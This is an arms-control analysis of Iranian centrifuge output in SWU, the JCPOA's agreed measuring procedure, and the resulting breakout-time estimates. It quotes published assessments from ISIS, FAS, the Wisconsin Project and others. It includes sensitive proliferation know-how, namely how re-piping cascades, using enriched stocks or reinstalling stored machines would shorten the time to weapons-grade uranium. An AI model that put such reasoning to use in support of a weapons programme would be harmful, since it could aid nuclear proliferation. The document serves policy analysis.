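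The World Nuclear Association puts commercial centrifuges at 40 to 100 SWU a year for European machines and about 350 for a very large American design. At Glaser's estimate for the P-1 type, 5,060 centrifuges would do 12,650 SWU a year. The same number of European machines at 40 SWU each would do 202,400, more than enough to fuel a large reactor. Whitaker tells trainee inspectors that the number of centrifuges in a plant is proportional to its capacity, but limits this to machines "of a particular design".

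### What SWU per year leaves out

How much weapons-grade uranium a plant can make depends on the arrangement of its cascades as well as its capacity in SWU per year. The arrangement can change the output by more than a factor of two. Glaser models a plant fed with natural uranium that has 6,000 P-1-type machines and a combined capacity of 15,000 SWU a year. The plant makes 38 to 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year if the operator leaves the cascades as they are and passes the product through them again, and 91 kg if the operator first re-pipes about a third of the machines into cascades designed for higher enrichment.

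The unmodified cascades use 387 SWU per kilogram of product, against 165 for the re-piped ones. Most of the extra work goes into tails that still contain about 2 percent uranium-235 after the first repeat pass and 7.6 percent after the second, which Glaser's operator discards. If the operator starts with a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, this waste matters much less and the unmodified cascades become slightly faster. With 2,000 machines, they would make 107 to 113 kg a year, compared with 93 kg after re-piping.

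A cascade also needs time to start. According to Whitaker, the operator fills every stage with feed, keeps the outlet valves closed while the gas circulates and the concentrations build up, and then gradually begins to withdraw product. Whitaker puts the start-up time at less than an hour for a centrifuge plant making reactor fuel, compared with 10 to 40 days for gaseous diffusion. Glaser's simulated cascade of 164 P-1-type machines takes 24 to 48 hours to settle after a change to enriched feed, and the second repeat pass takes about three and a half days to reach 90 percent. These delays hardly affect a year's production, but they matter if the whole job is meant to take a few weeks.

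An annual rating is also based on machines running all year. Wood and colleagues note that centrifuges are particularly likely to fail while speeding up or slowing down, so a plant can lose machines as well as time in an interruption. Impurities in the gas may also reduce output. Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006) suggests them as one reason American officials seemed to assume about 2 SWU a year for each of Iran's centrifuges when some outside analysts assumed 3. Even 2 was optimistic, since Holdren puts Iran's oldest type at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, less than half of what Glaser's model predicts for that type.

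## Estimating what one centrifuge produces

A plant's capacity is the number of its machines multiplied by what one machine produces. Inspectors could count the machines at Natanz exactly, but outsiders had to estimate how much each one produced. Their published estimates for the IR-1 have ranged from less than 0.5 to 15 SWU a year.

These estimates differ partly because some give nominal output and others give actual output. Nominal output is the theoretical maximum for a centrifuge. Actual output is the average per machine in a working plant, where some machines are broken, badly tuned or switched off. Figures below are per kilogram of uranium unless stated otherwise.

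The arms-control analyst Joshua Pollack collected every published estimate for the IR-1 that he could find and sorted them into nominal and actual. His list, in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), has 33 entries. These are some of them:

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Actual (SWU/year) | Nominal (SWU/year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Official sources | 7–15 | |
| May 2003 | IAEA sources | 12–14 | |
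| September 2003 | Senior Western officials | 2 | |
| March 2004 | Descent from Urenco's 4M machine | | 3 |
| January 2005 | Descent from Urenco's SNOR and CNOR machines | | 2 |
| May 2006 | Iranian official's television interview | 1.46 | 2.3 |
| May 2008 | Observed efficiency of 42 percent | 1 | 2.5 |
| February 2009 | Observed efficiency of 27–36 percent | 0.59–0.79 | 2.2 |
| November 2009 | IAEA reports | 1.0–1.5 | |
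| December 2009 | IAEA reports | 0.44–0.88 | |
| February 2010 | Multiple sources | 0.5–1.0 | 1.60–3.76 |

After 2004, nearly all the nominal figures were between 2 and 3. The actual figures kept falling, and by late 2009 most were below 1. Pollack noticed that they fell in bursts, each following the release of new information, and that a newcomer to the debate usually published the lower number first. He suspected that the very high figures of 2003 came from people who had just seen the IR-1 for the first time and were comparing it with modern centrifuges, even though its design dated from the 1960s.

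Analysts have estimated a centrifuge's output in three ways: from the machine's design, from what Iranian officials said about it, and from the uranium that went into and came out of the plant.

### Working from the design

Analysts can start estimating a centrifuge's output from the performance of the design it descends from, but experts disagreed about which design that was for the IR-1. In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) identified it as Urenco's 4M, which had four aluminium rotor segments, like the IR-1, and reportedly produced about 3 SWU a year. In 2005 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that the IR-1 descended from the SNOR and CNOR machines instead. The CNOR also produced about 3 SWU a year, but it had six segments, so each contributed about 0.5 SWU. A four-segment machine of that family should therefore produce about 2 SWU a year.

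Physics-based calculations support the lower figure. Houston Wood calculated a maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 SWU for the P-1, using computer codes that the American centrifuge programme had validated. Glaser's simpler model gives 2.5. Most experts settled on a figure close to Hibbs's, although ISIS continued to treat 3 as the maximum.

This method requires only the rotor's dimensions, its speed and a model of the gas flow, so it works without access to Iran. But it can produce only a nominal figure, because it cannot account for bad bearings, leaks or untrained operators. Those factors turned out to matter more than whether the ceiling was 2 or 3.

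### Working from what officials said

In April 2006 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave some detailed figures for the Natanz plant on Iranian television. Analysts could now calculate an output from Iran's own numbers, but they got different answers. Pollack lists five estimates of actual or nominal output based on this interview, including 1.36, 1.46, 2.3 and a range of 1.4 to 2.7.

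Even a clear statement may be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* warned in 2009 that Iranian officials had reason to brag, because enriching uranium under sanctions was a matter of national pride. It also said that the commonly cited figures for the IR-1 rested on hearsay at best and circular citation at worst. During the later negotiations, Iran had an incentive to understate output instead, because the less each machine produced, the more machines it could argue for.

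A machine's rating also depends on the unit. It is about 1.48 times as high in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) as in kilograms of uranium, and speakers often don't specify which they are using.

In August 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that IR-1s had a nominal output of over 3 SWU but in practice yielded less than 2. Heinonen and Henderson, in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, presume that he was measuring SWU in kilograms of UF6. In that case, the actual output was less than about 1.3 SWU measured in kilograms of uranium.

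Salehi's nominal figure supports their reading. Three SWU in UF6 terms is about 2.0 in uranium terms, close to Wood's calculation and to the 2.1 that Salehi himself had given in 2009. If he had meant uranium, his figure would have been higher than seems physically possible. Either way, "less than 2" is an upper bound consistent with every estimate made from IAEA data.

### Working from the uranium

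The third method is a material balance. An analyst takes the mass of enriched uranium that a plant produced over some period, uses the SWU formula to calculate how much work it took, scales the result up to a year and divides by the number of machines. This measures the plant's actual performance. The inputs are the mass of product, its enrichment, the enrichment of the tails (or the mass of feed, from which the tails enrichment can be calculated), the length of the period and the number of machines working. The IAEA's quarterly reports provided good data on some of these and poor data on others.

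*Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2012), by the Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch, estimates the average output of a centrifuge at Iran's main Natanz plant. By Iran's own estimate, the plant made 580 kg of low-enriched UF6 in the 111 days from 17 October 2011 to 4 February 2012. The number of operating machines grew from about 6,000 to about 8,500 in that time, so the Project used an average of 7,250. Assuming 4 percent product and 0.4 percent tails, it calculated 1,416 SWU for the period, equivalent to 4,656 SWU a year, or 0.64 SWU a year per machine.

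The arithmetic can be checked. The 580 kg of UF6 contained 392 kg of uranium. At 3.5 percent enrichment and 0.4 percent tails, the plant would have needed 3,908 kg of natural uranium and left 3,516 kg of tails:

SWU = (392 × 3.0846) + (3,516 × 5.4733) − (3,908 × 4.8689)

= 1,209 + 19,245 − 19,029 = 1,425

This is within one percent of the published total. At 4 percent enrichment, the level the Project gives, the same calculation comes to 1,744 SWU, or 0.79 per machine. The published total therefore fits a product enriched to 3.5 percent, the level the Project also uses for Iran's stockpile elsewhere on the page. The "4%" looks like a mistake, and the Project probably intended 0.64.

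Changing the product's enrichment level by half a percentage point changes the estimate by more than a fifth. The other inputs matter about as much. Each row below changes one of them and holds the rest constant.

| Assumption | SWU per machine per year |
|---|---|
| 3.5% product, 0.4% tails, 7,250 machines | 0.65 |
| 4% product | 0.79 |
| 0.3% tails | 0.77 |
| 0.48% tails | 0.57 |
| 6,000 machines | 0.78 |
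| 8,500 machines | 0.55 |

The tails figure of 0.48 percent is based on how much feed the plant used. Iran's description of its cascades implied ten kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, which gives tails of 0.4 percent. But Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that over the previous year the plant had used about thirteen kilograms of feed per kilogram of product. If that ratio continued into the winter, and if everything that wasn't product counted as tails, the tails would have averaged 0.48 percent.

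Some of the gas went into dump tanks instead of becoming product or tails. When a centrifuge vibrated or broke, operators emptied gas from the cascade into these tanks to keep it from diluting the product. Albright and Walrond estimate that this slightly enriched gas contained about ten percent of all the separative work at the plant. A calculation based on the product alone leaves out that work.

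### The 2009 dispute

The number of working machines was the hardest input to determine, and it was central to a public argument between two Washington research groups. In November 2009 Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in an article that Iran's newly revealed plant at Fordow was too small to be of much use to a weapons programme unless it was one of several. ISIS responded, FAS replied and ISIS published a rebuttal.

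FAS's conclusion depended on a low output per machine. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* used IAEA data from Natanz to estimate the "effective" capacity of an IR-1 at 0.44 SWU a year. FAS argued that the higher figures in the literature could not account for Natanz's output, and that Iran would have planned Fordow around the performance it was actually getting. David Albright and Paul Brannan of ISIS also used IAEA reports, but estimated the actual output at 1.0 to 1.5 SWU a year.

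ISIS set out its side more fully the following March in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010). The paper rejected measuring the product by weighing the cylinders where Iran collected it. IAEA inspectors had weighed 814 kg of enriched UF6 in those cylinders over the year to November 2009, but a full inventory at the end of the year found 969 kg, because some of the material was still in cold traps, chilled vessels that freeze the gas out. Albright and Walrond also argued that dividing the product by all the machines in cascades receiving uranium gave too low a figure for each one, since some of those machines were not running.

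The choice of product figure explains only a little of the disagreement. At 3.5 percent enrichment and 0.4 percent tails, 814 kg took about 2,000 SWU and 969 kg about 2,380. The number of machines receiving uranium peaked at about 5,000 that spring and had fallen to 3,936 by late 2009. Dividing the smaller total by 5,000 gives 0.40 SWU per machine, and dividing the larger by 3,936 gives 0.60. FAS's 0.44 is within this range, but ISIS's 1.0 is well above it. For 969 kg to imply an average of 1.0, only about 2,400 machines could have been working throughout the year.

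That may have been true. Neither group could observe the cascades directly, and the IAEA noted in 2011 that some centrifuges in cascades receiving uranium might not be enriching. If it was true, the two figures measure different things. FAS's is an average over every machine nominally in use, so it suits a forecast for a similar plant that runs equally badly. For a forecast in which Iran fixes its problems, ISIS's figure is more suitable because it is closer to the output of a working machine.

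Iran did fix some of them. In the ten weeks to the end of January 2010, the plant had one cascade fewer but raised its output to an annual rate of about 3,400 SWU, or 0.9 per machine. By then, ISIS had lowered its own range to 0.5–1.0. The later series from Albright and Walrond shows how the average changed over time, with two values for each period, one based on the number of machines at its start and the other on the number at its end.

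| Period | Using machines at start | Using machines at end |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 – May 2008 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| May – August 2008 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| February – May 2009 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| November 2009 – January 2010 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| August – October 2010 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| May – August 2011 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

FAS was closer to the truth about 2009. ISIS was right that the average would rise, but the average did not reach 1.0 in any period through August 2011, and it fell in the last year of the series. Albright and Walrond list several possible causes, including ageing machines, poor manufacturing and lasting damage from Stuxnet, the malware thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant. Stuxnet may also have contributed to the earlier peak. The machines it hit were mostly in a newer, less reliable part of the plant, so the average covered only the better machines while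 the damaged ones were out of service.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), Pollack instead averaged the latest estimates of actual output from six experts or groups. The mean was 0.97 SWU, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but these errors were probably not independent, since four of the six estimates came from the same few IAEA reports. Pollack also pointed out that the estimates were still falling. If the older ones were simply out of date, the average was too high.

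This kind of analysis became harder once the 2015 deal took effect. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), the IAEA's report of November 2015 was the last with detailed data on low-enriched uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* criticised the first quarterly report under the deal for being only seven pages long. While the limit of 5,060 machines was in force, outsiders therefore knew the exact number of IR-1s but could no longer work out how much each was producing.

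### The figures used in the negotiations

During the talks, the United States reportedly put an IR-1's output at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran at 0.66. The Washington Institute attributes both figures to analysts at ISIS and does not cite a document from either government. At 0.66, the 5,060 permitted machines would have had a combined capacity of about 3,340 SWU a year. At 1.0, they would have had a capacity of 5,060 SWU a year and a correspondingly shorter breakout time.

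Iran's figure was plausible, since it is almost the same as the Wisconsin Project's for the winter of 2011–12. The American figure was near the top of what the plant had achieved, and a government worried about cheating has good reasons to use the top of the range. A state racing for a bomb would try to run its machines as well as it could. Iran would also have thousands of spare IR-1s to replace broken ones, so breakdowns need not lower the average for long. Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, gave an average of 0.75 to 1 SWU in a Washington Institute paper of March 2015. In June, he and Henderson reported that IR-1s occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more. They thought the true potential might be higher still, because isolated sections of cascades and unreplaced machines had lowered the recorded output.

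An apparently semi-official Iranian study, published on the website nuclearenergy.ir, used a wider range of 0.76 to 1.2 SWU. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, accepted the range but thought the lower end more likely. They objected that the study allowed for inefficient cascades twice, first in its per-machine figure and again by raising the work needed for one weapon from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU. Actual output per machine is an average over a whole plant and already reflects the plant's faults, so the rest of the calculation should not include them again.

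### The advanced models

Estimates for Iran's later centrifuges are much less reliable. Before the deal, Iran had used only IR-1s to accumulate enriched uranium, so there was no production record for calculating the output of other models. The table combines figures from Iran Watch with others noted below. The last column converts Iran's claims on the assumption that they refer to UF6, which Iran Watch considers possible.

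| Model | Outside estimate (SWU/year) | Basis | Iranian claim | Claim converted from UF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | Measured: IAEA output data | | |
| IR-2m | 3–5 | Design: Pakistan's P-2 | | |
| IR-4 | 3–5 | Design: Pakistan's P-2 | | |
| IR-5 | 6 | ISIS estimate | 10 | 6.8 |
| IR-6 | 5.2 | Measured: IAEA output data | 10 | 6.8 |
| IR-6 | 6 | ISIS estimate | 10 | 6.8 |
| IR-7 | 11 | ISIS estimate | 20 | 13.5 |
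| IR-8 | 16 | ISIS estimate | 24 | 16.2 |
| IR-9 | 34 | ISIS estimate | 50 | 33.8 |

The Washington Institute gives a range of 3 to 5 SWU for the IR-2m and IR-4. Iran Watch gives a narrower range of 4 to 5, based on the capacity of Pakistan's P-2. This estimate also uses the design method and has the same weakness, because it assumes that Iran's version works as well as Pakistan's.

For the IR-8 and IR-9, the outside estimates almost exactly match Iran's claims converted from UF6 to uranium, so they may be little more than those claims in another unit. It is particularly hard to believe that Salehi's 24 SWU for the IR-8 was measured, because in May 2015 Iran had a single prototype without the pipes needed to receive uranium, and it did not feed an IR-8 until 2017. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, nonetheless told the US Senate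 that the machine was up to 16 times as powerful as an IR-1. That was a reasonable warning about what Iran might one day build, but not evidence of what the prototype could do.

The IR-6 is the only advanced model in the table with a figure based on production data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used the IAEA's May 2025 report to calculate that a cascade of 175 machines produces 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 per machine. That is about half of Iran's claim, and less than the claim even after conversion. If the other advanced models fall short by a similar margin, their real output would be well below even the outside estimates.

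### The agreed template and measuring procedure

The negotiators knew that disputes could arise over both a centrifuge's model and its output. Paragraph 54 of Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* required an agreed template for describing the eight permitted types of centrifuge. Paragraph 55 required an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. Both were due by Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. The Joint Commission's versions are dated 14 January, and the IAEA confirmed on 16 January that Iran had provided the template and agreed to the procedure.

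Neither document was public at first. The parties released them that December with other Joint Commission papers, "in a bid to dispel suspicions that Tehran is cheating", according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017), the French edition of its circular, contains both texts in full.

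In the template, Iran had to state the length of the rotor assembly, the inner diameter and material of the rotor tubes, the height and outer diameter of the casing, the number and material of the bellows, and the estimated output in SWU per year. For the IR-1, it also had to state the length of each tube. The IR-1's dimensions could not vary, because it was a proven machine with fixed specifications. The other models could vary by 5 percent in rotor length, 2 percent in tube diameter, 10 percent in casing height and 5 percent in casing diameter. Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval for any other deviation.

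Without these details to define the IR-1, Iran could have built a longer, more productive machine, continued to call it an IR-1, and stayed within the count of 5,060. The template does not include rotor speed, but it covers the tube material, which limits that speed. Iran had to give either the material's technical specifications or its maker's designation.

The output figure in the template is an estimate of what a model would produce once Iran had fully developed it, so it is closer to nominal than to actual output. Iran gave the completed template to the IAEA and the Joint Commission. The published version is a blank form that marks which boxes Iran had to fill in, so the public's only official figure for any model comes from the other document.

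That figure is for the IR-1, and the measuring procedure published by the European External Action Service (2016) sets it at 1.0 SWU per year, "based on historic experience". Iran was part of the Joint Commission, so it accepted a figure 50% higher than the one it had reportedly used in the talks. The figure was also at the top of the US range and slightly higher than the measurements available to outsiders suggest.

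Under the procedure, Iran and the other parties would use SWU per centrifuge to determine Iran's installed enrichment capacity in years 11, 12 and 13 of the deal, after the limit of 5,060 centrifuges expired. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran planned to build up its cascades of IR-2m and IR-4 machines in those years, which is why paragraph 55 names those two models and not the newer IR-6 and IR-8.

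For the IR-2m and IR-4, the parties agreed on a test. The IAEA would pick a cascade at random. Iran would feed it natural uranium at a constant rate for nine hours to let it settle, and then collect all the product and tails for three hours. Iran and the agency would both weigh the material and analyse half of each sample. The output per machine would follow from the separative work (SWU) done during those three hours:

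δU = (31,557,600 / tn) × SWU

Here t is the duration in seconds, n the number of centrifuges and 31,557,600 the number of seconds in a year. In three hours, a cascade of 174 centrifuges producing 4 SWU a year each would make only about 65 grams of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, so the weighing would have to be careful.

Each set of measurements was to be done twice and included runs with the feed rate 15 percent above and 15 percent below normal. The final figure would be the mean of the two results at the normal rate. Once Iran had installed a first IR-2m or IR-4 cascade at the start of year 11, this figure would determine how many more it could add, and the test would be repeated every eight months.

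Iran would therefore have had a reason to understate its machines' capacity. The procedure lets Iran specify the normal speed, feed rate and temperature, but it also requires the cascade to have the same layout as in production and lets inspectors check that every centrifuge is running. That last condition would make the IR-2m's figure slightly inconsistent with the IR-1's, which came from "historic experience" at a plant full of broken and idle machines. The parties never had to resolve this because the deal had collapsed by January 2026, when year 11 would have begun.

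## From 5,060 machines to a one-year breakout time

The US government said the deal would keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two to three months before. The year was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen estimated that if Iran acted openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide its activity, he estimated, analysing environmental samples would take at least two months and checking them at least one more, so at least a quarter of the year would be gone before the agency could confirm a violation.

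Breakout time covers only the production of the uranium. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon. Former American officials thought this could take about another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

### The basic calculation

Converting a number of machines into a breakout time takes two steps:

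capacity (SWU per year) = number of machines × output per machine

breakout time (months) = 12 × work for one weapon ÷ capacity

At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s have a capacity of 4,554 SWU a year. If enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes 5,000 SWU, the plant needs 12 × 5,000 ÷ 4,554 = 13.2 months.

Iran could also keep a stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. The 300 kg limit on this stock is measured as UF6, so it contains only 202.8 kg of uranium. Enriching enough uranium for a weapon takes about 5,000 SWU if the tails contain 0.35 percent uranium-235. With the same tails, producing a kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium takes 4.25 SWU, so the stock represents about 860 SWU of work already done and leaves 4,140 SWU to do.

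| Output per IR-1 (SWU/year) | Capacity of 5,060 IR-1s (SWU/year) | Months from natural uranium | Months with the 300 kg stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (Iran's figure in the talks) | 3,340 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 (low end of the US range) | 4,554 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| 1.0 (high end of the US range) | 5,060 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| 1.3 (Salehi's upper bound, converted from UF6) | 6,578 | 9.1 | 7.6 |

The stock shortens every estimate by about a sixth. The range of outputs has a larger effect, making the time in the first row almost twice the time in the last for the same number of machines.

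At 0.9 SWU per machine, each extra 100 kg of UF6 in stock would shorten the breakout time by about three weeks. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, expected the 5,060 machines to produce about 100 kg a month, so Iran would regularly have to export or dilute what it made to stay under the limit.

Uranium enriched to a higher level saves much more time per kilogram. In June 2015 Iran still had about 228 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, mostly as oxide, scrap and reactor fuel. Albright calculated that recovering 34 kg of it in the first six months would cut his average breakout estimate from 12–14 months to 10–11. Those 34 kg represent about 1,210 SWU, more than the entire permitted stock of 3.67 percent uranium. The American estimate left this material out once Iran had mixed it with aluminium for fuel, because officials thought recovering it would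 take too long. Albright disagreed, pointing out that Iraq had set up equipment for a similar job in four months in 1990.

### Why published estimates differ

Analysts using the same basic calculation published quite different results because they made different assumptions about the machines, the weapon and the starting material.

| Estimate | IR-1s | SWU per machine | SWU for one weapon | Starting material | Months |
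|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Project | 9,000 | 0.79 | 4,000 | Natural uranium | 6.8 |
| Wisconsin Project | 6,104 | 0.79 | 4,000 | Natural uranium | 10 |
| Wisconsin Project | 5,060 | 0.79 | 4,000 | Natural uranium | 12 |
| Heinonen, early 2015 | 6,500 | 1.0 | 5,000 | Natural uranium | about 9 |
| Heinonen and Henderson, June 2015 | 5,060 | 1.3 | 5,000 | Not stated | 7–8 |
| Albright, June 2015 | about 6,000 | Not stated | Not stated | 300 kg stock | 12–14 |

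The Wisconsin Project reached the same one-year figure as the US government partly by coincidence. It assumed weaker centrifuges and a smaller bomb, which cancelled each other out. It assumed a finished core of 16 kg, the amount in an Iraqi design from the 1980s. Allowing for a 20 percent loss in processing, Iran would have to produce 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, compared with the IAEA's planning figure of 27.8 kg. The Project's estimate would have been 15 months if it had used 5,000 SWU for the weapon, and nine and a half months if it had kept its own bomb but used 1.0 SWU per machine.

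The Project also gave a breakout time of 2.9 months for 5,060 machines that start with low-enriched uranium. That would require 1,053 kg of UF6, more than three times what the deal allowed Iran to keep.

Heinonen's nine-month estimate seemed to contradict the American one, and he wrote that it was important to know what parameters Washington had used. The number of machines explains most of the gap. He relied on media reports that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges in operation. With 5,060, his method gives 11.9 months.

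In their June paper for the Washington Institute, Heinonen and Henderson gave a later estimate of seven or eight months, which depends on a higher output per machine. They did not show the full calculation, but 1.3 SWU per machine and the 300 kg stock give 7.6 months, as in the first table. The 1.3 is doubtful as an average because it comes from Salehi's upper bound. Heinonen and Henderson also warned that the research cascades at the Natanz pilot plant could add 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, which would cut the breakout time to eight months even with the American figure for the IR-1. The final deal removed that possibility by requiring Iran to dismantle the large test cascades.

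Albright's estimate is harder to reconcile with the basic calculation. With 6,000 machines at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU and the 300 kg stock, the formula gives 8.3 to 9.2 months, but Albright's average was 12 to 14 months. His group and engineers at the University of Virginia had simulated Iran's cascades on a computer instead of dividing the work by the capacity.

Albright and Burkhard (2020) explain in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* why the simulation gives a longer time. The formula assumes ideal cascades, which lose no work to mixing, and Iran's were far from ideal. The simulation also follows a four-step process that A. Q. Khan developed for Pakistan. Iran would enrich natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, then to 60 and finally to weapons-grade. With about 1,250 kg of 3.5 percent UF6, it could skip the first step and save much time. The permitted stock was less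 than a quarter of that, so most of the uranium would need all four steps.

The exact method behind the US government's figure is classified, but Albright understood from American officials that it was similar to his own. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, attributes the one-year estimate to the observed performance of the IR-1 and to cascades not designed for making highly enriched uranium. The simple formula gives only 10 to 11 months with the American range for output and the permitted stock. A year is still a reasonable estimate because inefficient cascades would slow Iran down. However, the estimate depends on how many stored machines Iran could bring back in the meantime.

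### Getting more from the same machines

The limit applied to the number of IR-1s but not to their performance. If each ran at its theoretical maximum of about 2.1 SWU a year, 5,060 of them would have a capacity of 10,600 SWU a year. That would cut the breakout time to 5.6 months from natural uranium, or 4.7 months with the permitted stock.

No one had seen Iran average much more than 1 SWU. It could still improve on that by replacing broken machines promptly and keeping more centrifuges running. Iran might also keep its better cascades, and Albright's group had already lowered its estimates somewhat to allow for that.

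A rise in the IR-1's output probably would not have broken the limit. *Uranium* states in a footnote that, under the agreed measuring procedure, any significant improvement in the IR-1 would put Iran over the cap. But paragraph 27 limits the number of machines, and the procedure assigns the IR-1 a fixed value instead of testing it. If the IR-1s had started producing 1.3 SWU each, Iran would still have had 5,060 of them, and the parties would still have valued each at 1.0.

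It is unclear whether output did rise between 2016 and 2019. Without the IAEA's earlier production data, the figures from this period are assumptions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) put the plant's capacity at 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year by assuming 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine. Iran's confidential enrichment plan, which the Institute had seen, used "roughly 1" SWU per machine.

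Albright's forecast of 100 kg of UF6 a month, or about 811 kg of uranium a year, points to a lower output. With tails between 0.3 and 0.4 percent, making that much 3.67 percent uranium takes 3,170 to 3,780 SWU, or 0.63 to 0.75 per machine. Albright based the forecast on the plant's past performance, so it suggests that the American range was high for normal operation, though perhaps not for an all-out effort.

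There is also indirect evidence that output did not change much. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave an estimate of breakout time similar to the original 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States reportedly had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions. Those tests could show what the machines were capable of, but not how well Iran was running the ones at Natanz.

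### Would Iran use its stored machines?

The calculations so far mostly assume that Iran would race for a bomb with only the machines already in place. The main objection to the one-year figure was that Iran could also use the machines it would have in storage, about 12,350 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms.

Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, estimated a breakout time of about three months in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published a week before the final deal. He changed three assumptions. He reduced the weapons-grade uranium needed from 27 kg to 13 kg, which halved the time from 12 months to six. He then assumed that Iran would recover a sixth of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which reduced the time to four months. Finally, he assumed that Iran would bring back stored centrifuges, starting with the IR-2m machines, which reduced it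 to three.

So most of Kuperman's reduction came from the uranium, and only one month of it came from the "14,000 backup centrifuges" that he accused the Obama administration of ignoring. The smaller bomb is physically possible, but Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, doubted that Iran would choose it, since a country risking so much for its first weapon would probably want to be sure it worked.

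Nephew agreed with Kuperman that Iran would use its stored centrifuges, but replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran would first have to install, balance and start thousands of machines, which tend to break spectacularly if the work is rushed. He noted that Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year, so even two years of rapid expansion had not added 13,000.

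The Wisconsin Project's inventories broadly support Nephew's account. They show an increase at the main Natanz plant of about 2,400 centrifuges in the first year and 6,000 in the second, including the IR-2m machines. Nephew's total for the first year presumably includes Fordow, where Iran was also installing centrifuges.

The inventories also show that Iran could work faster for short periods. Between 10 November 2012 and 19 February 2013, it installed about 2,250 IR-1s at Natanz, or nearly four cascades a month. It did not start enriching with them, so this rate covers installation only. A year earlier, Iran had increased the number of IR-1s receiving uranium by 2,600 in three and a half months, but more than half of those were already installed.

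For their breakout estimates, Albright and Burkhard assumed that Iran could reinstall two cascades of IR-1s a month. Iran had installed them faster in its best periods, but this time it would also have to refit the pipework it had removed under the deal. At that rate, reinstalling all the stored IR-1s would take about three years, so most of Kuperman's 14,000 machines would not contribute to a first bomb.

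Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the spares. Nephew thought this would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then insist on making new IR-1s to replace broken ones. Legitimate production would make it harder for inspectors and intelligence agencies to spot parts meant for a secret plant, which he considered the greater danger. He also argued that inspectors could hardly miss the reinstallation of 13,000 machines. This didn't address Kuperman's concern, which was an open race after Iran had expelled the inspectors.

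### The 1,008 IR-2m machines

The IR-2m machines made up less than 8 percent of the centrifuges Iran would have in storage, but they were the most likely to affect a breakout. At 4.5 SWU each, they would have a combined capacity of 4,536 SWU a year, compared with 4,554 for the 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU each. Reinstalling them would roughly double the plant's capacity. The Institute for Science and International Security reports an output of 3.7 SWU for IR-2ms running in full cascades. At that rate, they would still increase capacity by more than four-fifths.

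The IR-2ms would also be quicker to install than IR-1s of the same total capacity. If Iran installed two cascades a month, it would need three months for the six cascades of IR-2ms, but 15 months for 30 cascades of IR-1s.

In August 2015 Albright, Houston Wood and Andrea Stricker calculated how this would affect the breakout time. The Institute later reported their result as seven months instead of 12. Albright and Burkhard obtained a similar result in 2020 with a calculator based on the earlier simulations. They assumed that Iran would reinstall 1,000 IR-2ms over three months while bringing back two cascades of IR-1s a month.

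The table compares their results with those from the simple formula. The formula uses 0.9 SWU for an IR-1 and 3.7 for an IR-2m, includes the 300 kg stock and assumes a constant installation rate.

| Machines Iran brings back | Simple formula (months) | Albright and Burkhard (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | |
| IR-1s, at two cascades a month | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| IR-1s at the same rate, plus 1,000 IR-2ms | 6.0 | 7–8 |

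The calculator gives longer times because it allows for inefficient cascades, even though its target is slightly lower, at 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27.8 kg. But the IR-2ms make a large difference in both methods.

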